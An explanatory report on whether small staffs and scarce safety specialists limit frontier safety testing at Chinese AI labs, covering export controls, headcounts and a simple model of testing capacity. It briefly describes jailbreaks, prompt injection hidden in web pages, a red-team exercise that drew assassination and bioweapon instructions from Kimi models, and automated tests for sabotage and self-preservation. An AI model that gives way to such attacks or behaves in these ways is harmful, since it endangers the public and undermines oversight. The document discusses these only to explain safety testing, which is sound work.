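# Small teams and scarce safety specialists at Chinese AI labs

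## Why staffing might limit safety work at Chinese AI labs

Several Chinese companies train AI models that come close to the most capable in the world, and some have a few hundred employees, while the leading American labs have thousands. Frontier safety is work on the severe risks of such models. It includes testing a model before release to see whether it would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it stays under the control of the people running it. Many observers think Chinese developers do less of this work than American ones. One of several explanations is that the Chinese companies lack the people to do it, because their teams are small and few researchers in China have run such tests.

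### The developers

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax are all, at least roughly, "lean developers", companies that train near-frontier models with hundreds rather than thousands of staff. DeepSeek, the best known, grew out of a Hangzhou hedge fund in 2023 and drew worldwide attention at the turn of 2025 with two cheap and capable models, V3 and R1. It has hundreds of staff. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of dispatches from the July 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, described it as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models and released the latest, K3, shortly before the conference. Z.ai, which called itself Zhipu until 2025, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. It has trained one version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips. MiniMax,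 in Shanghai, builds models for text, speech and video.

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent make a useful comparison with DeepSeek because they are much larger. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs the chatbot Doubao, and Tencent, which owns WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models. Each employs many tens of thousands of people, most of whom don't work on AI models. Companies of that size cannot easily claim to be short of staff, though they may still be short of people with the right experience.

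### US chip export controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has widened the rules since then, with some reversals, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client briefing. At the end of 2026, Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, is barred from selling Chinese customers its two newest generations, Blackwell and Rubin. Vetted Chinese firms are allowed to buy the older H200 and H20, but Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping those too, The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reported. Chinese companies had also been renting time on restricted chips in data centres abroad. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November limits this by requiring suppliers to get a licence if they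 know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. TechCrunch put the threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, a figure that appears in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Congress may go further. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three more export bills to the annual defence legislation, including one that would block sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months.

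Chinese labs have been using a mixture of hardware. In July, practitioners at the Shanghai conference told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's chips were roughly two generations behind the best foreign ones, and that training frontier models still relied largely on Blackwell-class machines reached through offshore partners. The new rule on rented computing power followed four months later, and Tencent's president said it "sets everyone back in China". Official permission to buy chips has also not always led to delivery. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, but that none had shipped by then. Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October.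 Compute, meaning the processing capacity of AI chips, is therefore scarce in China and getting scarcer, though the supply has never been close to zero.

### Testing a model for danger

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model or system fail or do harm in order to find its weaknesses. A red-teamer might invent a cover story to get a model to give a recipe for poison, or hide an instruction in a web page that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) will read. In September 2026, the Indian newspaper Mint reported that Moonshot was reviewing its Kimi models after a red-teaming exercise in which researchers got them to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons.

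A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. To assess the risk of an attack on a company's network, for example, testers break the attack into steps, give the model tasks that stand in for those steps, and compare its results with a yardstick, such as what a skilled human manages in the same time. Red-teamers test whether someone can get past the model's safeguards, whereas evaluators test how much damage the model could do if someone did.

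A model's score on a capability test depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out its full ability. A model that fails a task when someone types a single question may succeed when it has a web browser, a place to run code, twenty attempts and a little extra training on similar problems. A low score can therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the testers didn't try hard enough to find it. Hurried or inexperienced teams will tend to underestimate a model's abilities, which makes the model seem safer than it is.

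Most of the companies above release at least some of their models as open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters, modify them and run the model on their own machines. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can fix a fault after release, cut off an abusive user or withdraw the model. None of this works once the weights are public. Nobody can recall the copies, and users can retrain them to remove the refusals. Testing therefore has to happen before the release to influence it.

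Graylin and colleagues report that DeepSeek intends to stay open-weight. Alibaba has kept certain models closed, which the heads of Chinese labs attributed to business reasons. They also said the government was not pressing them to close their models, although Reuters and the *Financial Times* had reported in July that Chinese authorities were considering restricting foreign access to the most capable ones.

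### The two senses of *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which makes it harder to count a Chinese company's safety staff. English speakers tend to use "safety" for preventing harm in general, as with a faulty aircraft, and "security" for protection against an adversary. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) drew this distinction when the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In Chinese, the meaning depends on context. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, warned that this ambiguity often makes it unclear which kinds of extreme risk a Chinese speaker means.

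*Anquan* means both safety and security, and in official use the security sense is strongly political. People close to China's regulators told Graylin and colleagues that safety in practice meant security and control of information. Paul Triolo, who wrote their dispatches' section on testing, found that *anquan* had more often referred to public safety and social stability than to weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control, though he thought the conference showed this was beginning to change.

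Safety in the political sense has a detailed procedure. A company that wants to launch a chatbot legally in China must first file the model with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, and satisfy its standards. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and official language, reviewed one set of these standards in July 2025. The regulator lists 31 risks. Some would be familiar abroad, but violations of "core socialist values", which include undermining national unity and social stability, are at the top of the list. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every language and type of output that the service offers, and update it at least once a month. In one set of sample questions, written partly by a body involved in drafting the standard, support for Uyghur cultural preservation counts as a threat to national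 unity.

The group then tested the results by asking three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models recommended none and gave stock replies about the government's efforts on behalf of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's Qwen named some programmes and also praised official work in the region.

Keeping a model's output within legal and political rules in this way is content safety, and the Chinese standard calls testing with the question bank "red-teaming". An employee could spend years writing and updating those questions, which the regulator would count as "safety" work, without ever testing whether a model can help design a pathogen. Mint reported that DeepSeek says it carries out red-team tests throughout the development of its models, but that could mean testing for prohibited content or for dangerous capabilities.

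Specialists have disagreed over a similar case. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and a subsidiary of ByteDance, signed a pledge on AI *anquan* that included red-teaming. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took it as evidence of a surprising consensus between Chinese and American developers on guarding against catastrophic risks. China Media Project objected that ten of the signatories had also contributed to the content standard, which probably showed what they meant by *anquan*. This is a reasonable point about the word, but it does not prove that the signatories do no frontier testing, since a company can comply with the censors and also test its models for bioweapons risks.

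Counting safety specialists is more useful than counting all "safety staff". A specialist is someone who has designed, run or interpreted frontier-safety tests, which excludes content reviewers and even very good general machine-learning engineers. A firm could therefore have many people with *anquan* ("safety" or "security") in their job titles and hardly any specialists.

### The claim and its rivals

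The claim is that Chinese labs, especially the lean developers, do little frontier red-teaming and dangerous-capability evaluation mainly because they have too few people, and too few with the right experience.

The claim that staffing limits safety work at Chinese AI labs combines the lean developers' small headcounts with a scarcity of safety specialists. The closest to a direct statement about the scarcity comes from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology, which in October 2026 called the main bottleneck of China's AI safety ecosystem "not ideological but material", meaning money and jobs. It complained that a graduate in China who cares about AI risk finds an underfunded doctoral track or a handful of posts, and then has to get a "real" job. This describes careers across the whole country, with much of it about independent organisations, and doesn't show how DeepSeek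 divides up its own staff.

The last part of the claim is that testing needs rare skills. Triolo, in Graylin and colleagues, argues that evaluating a frontier model takes far more than typing questions into it, and that the institutions with the necessary engineering knowledge are the ones that train such models. This supports the claim, but DeepSeek trains frontier-scale models, so by Triolo's reasoning its engineers should already have much of the technical skill. It might instead lack engineers with spare time, or staff who know enough about pathogens or cyberattacks to write a good test. The claim depends on an inference from China having few specialists to DeepSeek leaving tests undone for lack of testers.

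Another explanation for limited safety testing is a shortage of chips. Several people whom Graylin met in Shanghai argued that American export controls leave Chinese labs with fewer resources for testing. They have an interest in saying so, since Chinese contacts asked for relief from American restrictions more often than anything else. They may still be right, because a long evaluation with many attempts per task uses processors that could be training or serving a model. The chip and staffing explanations also overlap. Graylin points out that the chip shortage takes up engineering time, because someone has to adapt the models to domestic chips. At a company of a few hundred people, those may be the same engineers who would otherwise build the tests.

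The other competing explanation is that the labs could find both the people and the chips for safety work but mostly do not want to. Graylin found that leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than as research worth doing for its own sake, already see the existing rules as a burden, and have little concern about loss of human control. If he is right, a lack of safety specialists at a Chinese lab would result from the company's choices, since a firm that does not value the work will not advertise for people to do it. His evidence comes from conversations around a single conference, mostly with people he does not name, so it is weaker than staff lists or test reports would be.

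## What it means for staff, rather than chips, to be the limit

If staff rather than chips limit a lab's safety testing, more staff would let the lab do more testing, but more chips alone would not. Staff are then the binding constraint. For example, if a bakery has four ovens and one baker, who can keep only one oven busy, a second baker would let it make more bread, but a fifth oven would not. This is true even if ovens are expensive and the owner often complains about their price.

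Evidence that an input is scarce therefore doesn't show that it binds. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) uses this point to help developing countries choose which economic reforms to try first. It assesses each obstacle by the gain in welfare from easing it slightly, leaving aside any side effects on the others. The gain is zero when the obstacle doesn't bind. The paper advises governments to start where the gain is largest, which may not be where the obstacle looks worst. For instance, abolishing a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing might hardly affect growth if firms have little they want to invest in. American export controls are the most conspicuous obstacle for Chinese labs, but that doesn't show whether relaxing them would lead to more safety tests.

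### Headcount, expertise and attention

When people say a lab has too few staff for safety work, they may mean that it lacks people, expertise or attention, and each shortage has a different remedy.

Most employees would never run a safety test, so a low total headcount affects testing only indirectly. In a company of 300, nobody may be free to take over an engineer's work while she spends a month on evaluations. Hiring more general engineers would help.

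Expertise here means the number of safety specialists a lab has. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), a working paper on the economics of AI testing, explains why such people are rare. Writing a hard test question takes knowledge of the subject, judgment that can't be reduced to rules, familiarity with how AI systems fail, and skill in designing tests, and few people have all four. An eminent virologist who has never worked with AI models may write questions that are too easy, or that a model can answer without understanding them. A lab short of expertise has to recruit or train specialists, which takes longer than hiring engineers.

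Attention is the share of the specialists' time that goes to testing. A lab might employ ten people who know how to run these tests and have all ten adapting its models to Huawei chips. Its managers could fix this within a week by reassigning them, so a shortage of attention is partly a choice. Reassigning people is more disruptive at a developer with a small staff, where moving two may delay a release.

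A lab's capacity for safety testing is its number of specialists multiplied by the time each has free for testing. Five specialists with eight free weeks each supply 40 specialist-weeks, and so do ten with four weeks each. The lab's total headcount affects both numbers but is not itself part of the calculation.

### A simple formula

Suppose that every test takes a fixed amount of specialist time and a fixed number of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). The number of tests a lab completes is then the smallest of three quantities:

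- specialist-weeks available ÷ specialist-weeks per test
- GPU-hours available ÷ GPU-hours per test
- the number of tests the lab would run if it had all the staff and chips it needed

Economists call this kind of fixed recipe a Leontief production function. The third quantity, the number of tests the lab wants, is a cap no matter how many people and chips the lab has.

In this invented example, a lab wants to run 40 tests before it releases a model. Each test takes 3 specialist-weeks and 2,000 GPU-hours. The lab has five specialists with eight weeks each, or 40 specialist-weeks, and has set aside 100,000 GPU-hours. It has enough staff time for 13 tests (40 ÷ 3, rounded down) and enough GPU-hours for 50, so it completes 13. The table shows what happens when one thing changes at a time.

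| Invented case | Staff allow | Chips allow | Lab wants | Tests completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 13 | 50 | 40 | 13 |
| Twice the chips | 13 | 100 | 40 | 13 |
| 15 specialists instead of 5 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Automated tests, 5 specialists | 80 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Automated tests, twice the chips | 80 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Lab wants only 5 tests | 13 | 50 | 5 | 5 |

At the starting point, staff are the limit. The 13 tests use 26,000 GPU-hours, so the lab could lose almost three-quarters of the chips it set aside and still run all of them. A sixth specialist would raise the number of tests to 16. A lab with 15 specialists already completes every test it wants, so hiring another would add nothing.

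### How automation can reverse the answer

In the rows with automated tests, software does most of the writing and grading. Each test now takes half a specialist-week but 5,000 GPU-hours, because AI models generate the scenarios, play the other parts in them and judge the results. The same five specialists could handle 80 tests, but there are only enough chips for 20. Chips are therefore the limit, and tripling the number of specialists would not allow any more tests.

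If the lab wants more tests than it can run, chips are the limit when a test needs more GPU-hours per specialist-week than the lab has, and staff are the limit when it needs fewer. The lab has 2,500 GPU-hours per specialist-week. It could therefore be short of staff for tests done by hand, which need about 670, and short of chips for automated tests, which need 10,000.

Some of this automation already exists. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, released a tool called Bloom that takes a description of a behaviour, invents scenarios meant to provoke it, runs them and scores the transcripts. Its researchers produced tests for four behaviours, including sabotage and self-preservation, and ran them on 16 models. They reported that designing, refining and generating the tests took "only a few days". On 40 transcripts also scored by people, the best AI judge's scores had a correlation of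 0.86 with the human scores. Anthropic has since combined Bloom with Petri, a broader tool that it handed over to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, and labs anywhere can use it. A Chinese developer with few staff could save a lot of their time this way, at least on tests of behaviour, which need no knowledge of pathogens.

Automation still leaves some work for staff. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on software that writes tests for AI agents, 65 per cent of the generated tests ran and gave substantive results on the first attempt, and someone has to repair the rest. *EvalBuilder* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 16 hours to build a cheap substitute for an expensive benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). The agents started with the expensive benchmark and several models' results on it, so human experts had already decided what to measure.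 The substitute was also meant to be cheaper to run, so automation need not increase compute use as it does in the invented example.

### A lab that wants few tests

In the last row of the table, the lab wants only five tests. These take 15 specialist-weeks and 10,000 GPU-hours, leaving most of its staff time and nine-tenths of its chips unused. Adding specialists or chips would make no difference. The lab is like the country whose firms have nothing to invest in, where cheaper borrowing achieves little.

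In this case an additional specialist would have nothing to do, but from outside the lab can easily seem short of staff. It might employ only two specialists, who have 16 specialist-weeks between them, enough for exactly five tests. An observer who counted the specialists and the tests would find the staff fully occupied and conclude that the lab needed more of them. Counting staff therefore can't show whether a lab tests little because it has few specialists or has few specialists because it wants little testing.

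A lab may also want more tests than its managers say it does. They may say five tests are plenty because a sixth would take an engineer away from training the next model. If they had more engineers, they would run more tests, so by the definition above the lab wants more than five. A lab without specialists may not even know which tests it should want. No one can tell from a company's statements how many tests it wants, and its managers may never have worked it out.

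The other quantities in the formula are also partly decisions, such as giving the specialists eight weeks and setting aside 100,000 GPU-hours. If the invented lab's managers allowed only four weeks, the staff could complete six tests by hand, and the formula would show a staff shortage even though the lab already employed the people it needed.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes there is only one way to run a test, but a lab can usually substitute people for chips, or chips for people, to some extent. Suppose the invented lab runs 10 tests by hand and 16 automated ones. This takes 38 specialist-weeks and exactly 100,000 GPU-hours, and the total of 26 tests is more than either method achieves alone. A sixth specialist would raise the total to 27, and 10 per cent more GPU-hours would raise it to 28. More staff or more chips would each allow more tests, so neither is the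 only limit.

It is unclear how far people and chips replace each other in practice. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this for AI research in general in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly firms shift from one input to the other when relative prices change. Zero means that the inputs are used in fixed proportions, as in the formula, and anything above one means that they replace each other easily. The first estimate was 2.58, because the labs had bought far more computing power per employee as it became much cheaper relative to wages. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for experiments near the frontier needing more computing power as models grew, the estimate fell to roughly zero.

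They don't know which version is right, and their data are thin. For example, they assumed that every lab in every year spent a third as much compute on research as on training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a more recent economic model, says only that compute for experiments "could be" a strong complement to research labour. Safety testing may be closer to the fixed recipe, since a lab has to run a dangerous-capability evaluation on the full-size new model, but this is a guess by analogy.

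Skilled testers can also save compute directly. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, researchers cut the compute for one large set of question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. For tests of AI agents, the best reductions were by a factor of 2 to 3.5. *Optimal stopping*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), presents a tool that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough. Tests that use less compute carry a risk for safety work, however. Zhu and colleagues point out that a benchmark can rank models correctly while all its scores are too high or too low. A lab that wants to know whether its model can help with a cyberattack needs accurate scores as well as an accurate ranking.

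The formula also leaves out the time available before release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers of American models say they now get days with a new model where they used to get weeks. If the invented lab had one week before release, its five specialists could complete one test by hand. Fifteen could in theory complete five, but three people can't always finish in a week what takes one person three weeks, because some steps depend on the results of others. The release date would then limit testing as much as the number of staff would.

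Skill affects how good a lab's tests are as well as how many it can run. Esposito and Zhang argue that ten thousand less expert evaluators cannot replace a hundred highly expert ones, because they mostly write easy and middling questions that the best models already answer. This is plausible, but their evidence is indirect. They use pay data from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI work, on more than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance professionals. Those on the hardest quarter of tasks earned a premium about 28 percentage points higher than those on the easiest quarter. Scarce skills evidently cost more, but the data do not compare the tests that experts and non-experts produce.

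There is also no natural limit to the time or compute that one test can take. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls it an open question how much elicitation a dangerous-capability evaluation needs, since testers can always find another way to improve a model's score. Compute matters here as much as skill. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about 8 per cent of the institute's cyber tasks were solvable only when the AI agent could process at least 10 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write).

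A lab short of specialists or chips can therefore give each test less staff time or computing power instead of running fewer tests. If the invented lab's five specialists gave each test one week instead of three, they would complete all 40, and a count of tests would show no shortage. The shortage would appear only as dangerous abilities that the testers missed.

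## How many people the labs employ

A lab's total size limits how many people it can spare for safety work. DeepSeek's size is uncertain. The last official figure dates from early 2025, when the founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the team had 160 people, according to Liu's September 2026 article for the business news service Yicai, *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers*. Later figures come from visitors, investors, unnamed insiders and author lists, and those for mid-2026 differ by about a hundred people.

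### DeepSeek in mid-2026

The lower figure comes from people close to the company. In *DeepSeek成立以来规模最大扩招，意味着什么？*, the technology reporter Jiang Fan (姜, 2026) cited one who said in June that DeepSeek had never had more than 200 staff, over half of them working on algorithms. *DeepSeek Before V4*, an English summary of Chinese reporting from before the V4 model came out in April, also gives a total of about 200, with a little over 100 in research. The research team has three main groups of a few dozen people each, for model architecture, infrastructure and data. Researchers have only two ranks, Liang and everyone else, and Liang goes to every team's meetings.

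Niko McCarty, a science writer who visited DeepSeek in June 2026, reported that it had roughly 300 employees. Some of his readers added that most of DeepSeek's staff work in Beijing, although it is usually described as a Hangzhou company. It has main offices in both cities, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026), so a visitor to one would see only part of the company. In China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, a writer who toured DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax in May described generally meeting just a few people at each, all trying to make a good impression.

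Both figures could be right if they count different people. For example, the higher one may include interns, whom DeepSeek accepts in every kind of post it advertised in June.

### Why authors are not employees

DeepSeek's technical papers list the people who worked on each model, and outsiders can check these lists, unlike the figures from insiders. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, analysed the lists. The report on V3, the model from the turn of 2025, has 197 authors. It lists 148 people under research and engineering, 30 under data annotation (labelling the examples that a model learns from) and 17 under business and compliance. Two more had double roles that included research and engineering, for a total of 150 researchers and engineers. At about the same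 time, Liang put the company's staff at 160, fewer than the 197 people on the V3 list.

Zegart and Johnston counted 223 people across DeepSeek's first five papers. Of these, 31 had worked on all five and 22 on only one. A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution added the papers on V3.2 and V4. The total rose to 356, and 31 people appeared on all seven papers. They should be the same 31, since anyone on all seven was also on the first five.

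DeepSeek's total is cumulative, so someone who worked on one paper in 2024 and then left still counts in 2026. The growth from 223 to 356 therefore doesn't mean that DeepSeek hired 133 people. TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026) found that even the newest list, of nearly 300 researchers and engineers, marked ten as having left.

Some authors may never have worked for DeepSeek. Zegart and Johnston looked up their careers in OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic publications, and found that 15 of the 201 with known affiliations were currently at American institutions, including Boston Children's Hospital, Google and the drug company Otsuka. These people could be outside collaborators or former staff, or OpenAlex could have confused them with others of the same name, which is easy to do with common Chinese names. The average author in the study had 61 publications,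 which is surprisingly many if most of DeepSeek's researchers were born around 2000, as *DeepSeek Before V4* reports. A few prolific academics could raise the average, but mistaken identities probably contributed.

Author lists can also leave employees out. DeepSeek's first paper named 53 people in business, compliance, data annotation and design but did not list any of them as authors. Forty of them were listed as authors on later papers.

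The lists are still useful as a rough check. At the turn of 2025, DeepSeek credited 150 researchers and engineers and had about 160 staff. In April 2026 it credited nearly 300, which at the same ratio would imply a little over 300 staff, close to McCarty's figure. If the insiders' limit of 200 is correct, about a third of those credited must have been interns, former staff or outsiders. That is possible, so the best available estimate for June 2026 is 200 to 300 staff.

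### The plan to double every department

DeepSeek said in a recruitment notice on 25 June 2026 that it intended to at least double the staff of every department (AsiaOne, *China's DeepSeek plans to at least double staff in all departments*, 2026). This would give it at least 400 to 600 people, depending on its starting size. In September Cui Tianyi, who leads the team building DeepSeek's "harness" (the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks), advertised about 150 more jobs. An investor then told the Chinese news portal Phoenix that the company was aiming for 1,000 staff by the end of the year (凤凰网, *DeepSeek今年将扩招到1000人*, 2026). On 27 October TechNode cited a Chinese report that the team was growing rapidly, but gave no new total. DeepSeek may therefore have anything from a few hundred to nearly 1,000 people at the end of 2026.

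Most of the advertised jobs have little to do with safety testing. Liu lists seven categories in the June notice: full-stack development and algorithms, core AI systems, operations, product development, data strategy, deep-learning research and corporate functions. Cui wanted engineers with two to ten years' experience to maintain and rewrite the systems behind DeepSeek's services, because data, training jobs and user requests were growing quickly. According to the Phoenix article, DeepSeek is also recruiting for post-training, the stage in which developers teach a finished base model how to behave, including what to refuse. DeepSeek had neglected this work because Liang considered it a job for the big technology companies.

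In its newest advertisements, in late November, DeepSeek was looking for *anquan* specialists who could exploit software vulnerabilities, review code, trace attacks and automate the search for flaws, according to *DeepSeek扩大AI代理团队招聘 加速布局自动化办公*, an article in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (联合早报). Someone with these skills could help test whether a model is dangerous in a cyberattack. But the newspaper describes the posts as part of DeepSeek's expansion into AI agents, and the people hired could spend all their time protecting the company's own products.

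### Whether DeepSeek had to be small

Money probably didn't keep DeepSeek small. The Information (2026) reported that the company relied entirely on Liang's own money until spring 2026, when it sought outside investors after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed it. Investors close to the company told Caixin's *DeepSeek Plans Major Hiring Spree After $7.4 Billion Funding Round* (2026) that the first round reached RMB 50 billion. About 30 billion came from outsiders, including Tencent and a state-backed AI fund, and about 20 billion from Liang himself, according to Perfil's *DeepSeek planea duplicar el tamaño de todos sus departamentos tras nueva financiación*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. With that much to invest, Liang could presumably have paid for another hundred engineers earlier.

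The company has since raised a second round twice as large. *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*, an article in the Chinese-language World Journal (世界新聞網), puts the November round at RMB 105.5 billion. If a safety specialist cost RMB 3 million a year, a figure invented for illustration, fifteen would cost RMB 45 million a year, less than a thousandth of the first round. Even if the true cost were ten times as high, it would be under 1 per cent of the first round.

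Investors also have little power to decide how large DeepSeek should be or what its staff should do. Most outside investors have no voting rights, and they had almost no room to negotiate terms, according to the World Journal article. Liang still owned 67.4 per cent of the company after the November round, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising*.

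People may be harder to get than money. Liang told potential investors in May that they could take part in DeepSeek's fundraising only if they promised not to poach his staff, according to a Chinese media report that nobody has independently verified (GMT8 Press, *China's DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise*). If the report is accurate, he worried about losing the people he had, which is one reason DeepSeek might struggle to reach 1,000 quickly. It doesn't explain why the company stayed at 200 or 300 for so long, when Liang was funding it himself and hadn't yet announced any plan to expand.

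### The other developers

Moonshot is the clearest case of a company choosing to stay small. According to the Phoenix article, it has about 300 people and did not grow even after its K3 model became a great success. The Straits Times' *China's next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* reported in November that Moonshot was valued at about $50 billion, so it too could presumably afford more staff.

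Z.ai is considerably larger. Its 2025 IPO prospectus listed 883 employees, and an outside estimate cited in the Phoenix article puts the total at about 1,000 in 2026, which is at the upper edge of "hundreds rather than thousands." Both figures cover the whole company, including sales and administrative staff as well as researchers.

Big technology groups such as Alibaba and Tencent are harder to compare because their total headcounts don't show how many people build Qwen or Hunyuan. *DeepSeek 大徵才 人力將倍增 補齊邁向商業化各項能力*, a June 2026 article on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News, estimates that ByteDance has 2,000 people working on Doubao. It puts Anthropic at 3,000 and OpenAI at more than 5,000.

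The Anthropic estimate was probably out of date when it appeared. Anthropic had 5,300 employees on 30 September, according to a summary of its filing with the American stock-market regulator in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. If both figures were right, the company would have hired 2,300 people in about three months. The OpenAI figure comes from the same set of estimates and may also be too low.

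| Developer | Staff | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 160 | Early 2025 | Founder's statement, in Liu |
| DeepSeek | No more than 200 | June 2026 | Person close to the company, in 姜 |
| DeepSeek | About 300 | June 2026 | Visitor's report, by Niko McCarty |
| DeepSeek | 1,000 (target) | End of 2026 | Investor, in 凤凰网 |
| Moonshot AI | About 300 | September 2026 | Press report, in 凤凰网 |
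| Z.ai | 883 | 2025 | Prospectus, in 凤凰网 |
| Z.ai | About 1,000 | September 2026 | Outside estimate, in 凤凰网 |
| ByteDance (Doubao only) | 2,000 | June 2026 | Press estimate, in 聯合新聞網 |
| OpenAI | Over 5,000 | June 2026 | Press estimate, in 聯合新聞網 |
| Anthropic | About 940 | End of 2024 | Company filing, in IBTimes UK |
| Anthropic | 5,300 | 30 September 2026 | Company filing, in IBTimes UK |

Much of the gap between American and Chinese developers is recent, at least in Anthropic's case. At the end of 2024 Anthropic had about 940 people, roughly as many as Z.ai has now and DeepSeek reportedly wants. It was about six times the size of DeepSeek then, and probably 10 to 25 times the size in mid-2026.

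### What a given share of staff would yield

The table shows how many people would work on frontier safety if a company assigned a fixed share of its employees to it. It covers a company the size of Moonshot, one the size that DeepSeek is said to be aiming for, and one with 3,000 staff.

| Share of staff | 300 staff | 1,000 staff | 3,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| 2% | 6 | 20 | 60 |
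| 5% | 15 | 50 | 150 |
| 10% | 30 | 100 | 300 |

A small company cannot make up for this by testing proportionally less, because the number of tests a model needs depends on what the model can do, not on how many people built it. The invented lab that wanted to run 40 tests by hand needed 15 specialists with eight free weeks each. Those 15 would be 5 per cent of the staff at a company of 300 and 0.5 per cent at a company of 3,000. If DeepSeek took them all from a research team of a little over 100, it would need roughly one researcher in seven.

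The burden is much lighter when measured in working time. The 40 tests take 120 specialist-weeks. A company of 300 people who each work 46 weeks a year has 13,800 working weeks, so testing one model would use less than 1 per cent of them. The 15 specialists could spend the rest of the year on other work. The company's difficulty would be having 15 people with the right skills free in the same two months before a release.

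This assumes that a test takes three specialist-weeks. If it took 30, testing one model would use almost 9 per cent of the working year at a company of 300 and less than 1 per cent at a company of 3,000. At that rate, a company of 300 that released three models a year would need about a quarter of its staff time for testing.

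## Who does safety work inside the labs

Safety work at an AI company involves at least five jobs that call for different people. Some staff review content and file the model with the regulator. Engineers train the model to refuse harmful requests, and security staff protect the product from attackers. Evaluators measure whether the model could help someone cause severe harm. Someone then has to decide whether to release the model.

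| Job | What the staff do | Useful background | Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content review and filing | Write test questions, check answers, screen training data, deal with the regulator | Law, policy, media, data labelling | Compulsory for a public chatbot |
| Safety training | Teach the model to refuse harmful requests and build filters for what it misses | Machine learning | Needed in practice, to pass the content tests |
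| Product security | Protect systems and users' data, limit what AI agents can do | Computer security | Guidelines on agents since 2026 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Measure what the model could do for an attacker, or without human control | Cybersecurity, biology, test design | Left to the lab |
| Release decision | Weigh the results, then release, restrict or delay | Senior management | Regulator must accept the filing, the rest is left to the lab |

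Some of these jobs need similar enough skills that a small lab can share staff between them. A security engineer who looks for vulnerabilities in the company's own software has most of the skills needed to test whether a model can find them, so she can help with a cyber evaluation. But the lab probably has nobody in another job who can judge a model's advice on growing a pathogen.

Deciding whether to release a model takes little time but requires authority, because an evaluator's results change nothing if no one is prepared to delay a launch over them. Outsiders can rarely tell who has that authority. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, had experts grade nine AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which found that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had published neither a safety framework nor a governance structure. American companies have published more but aren't always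 clear either. The reviewers couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind can stop a release without the executives' agreement, and they wanted OpenAI's leaders to lose the power to overrule its safety advisory group.

### What Chinese rules require

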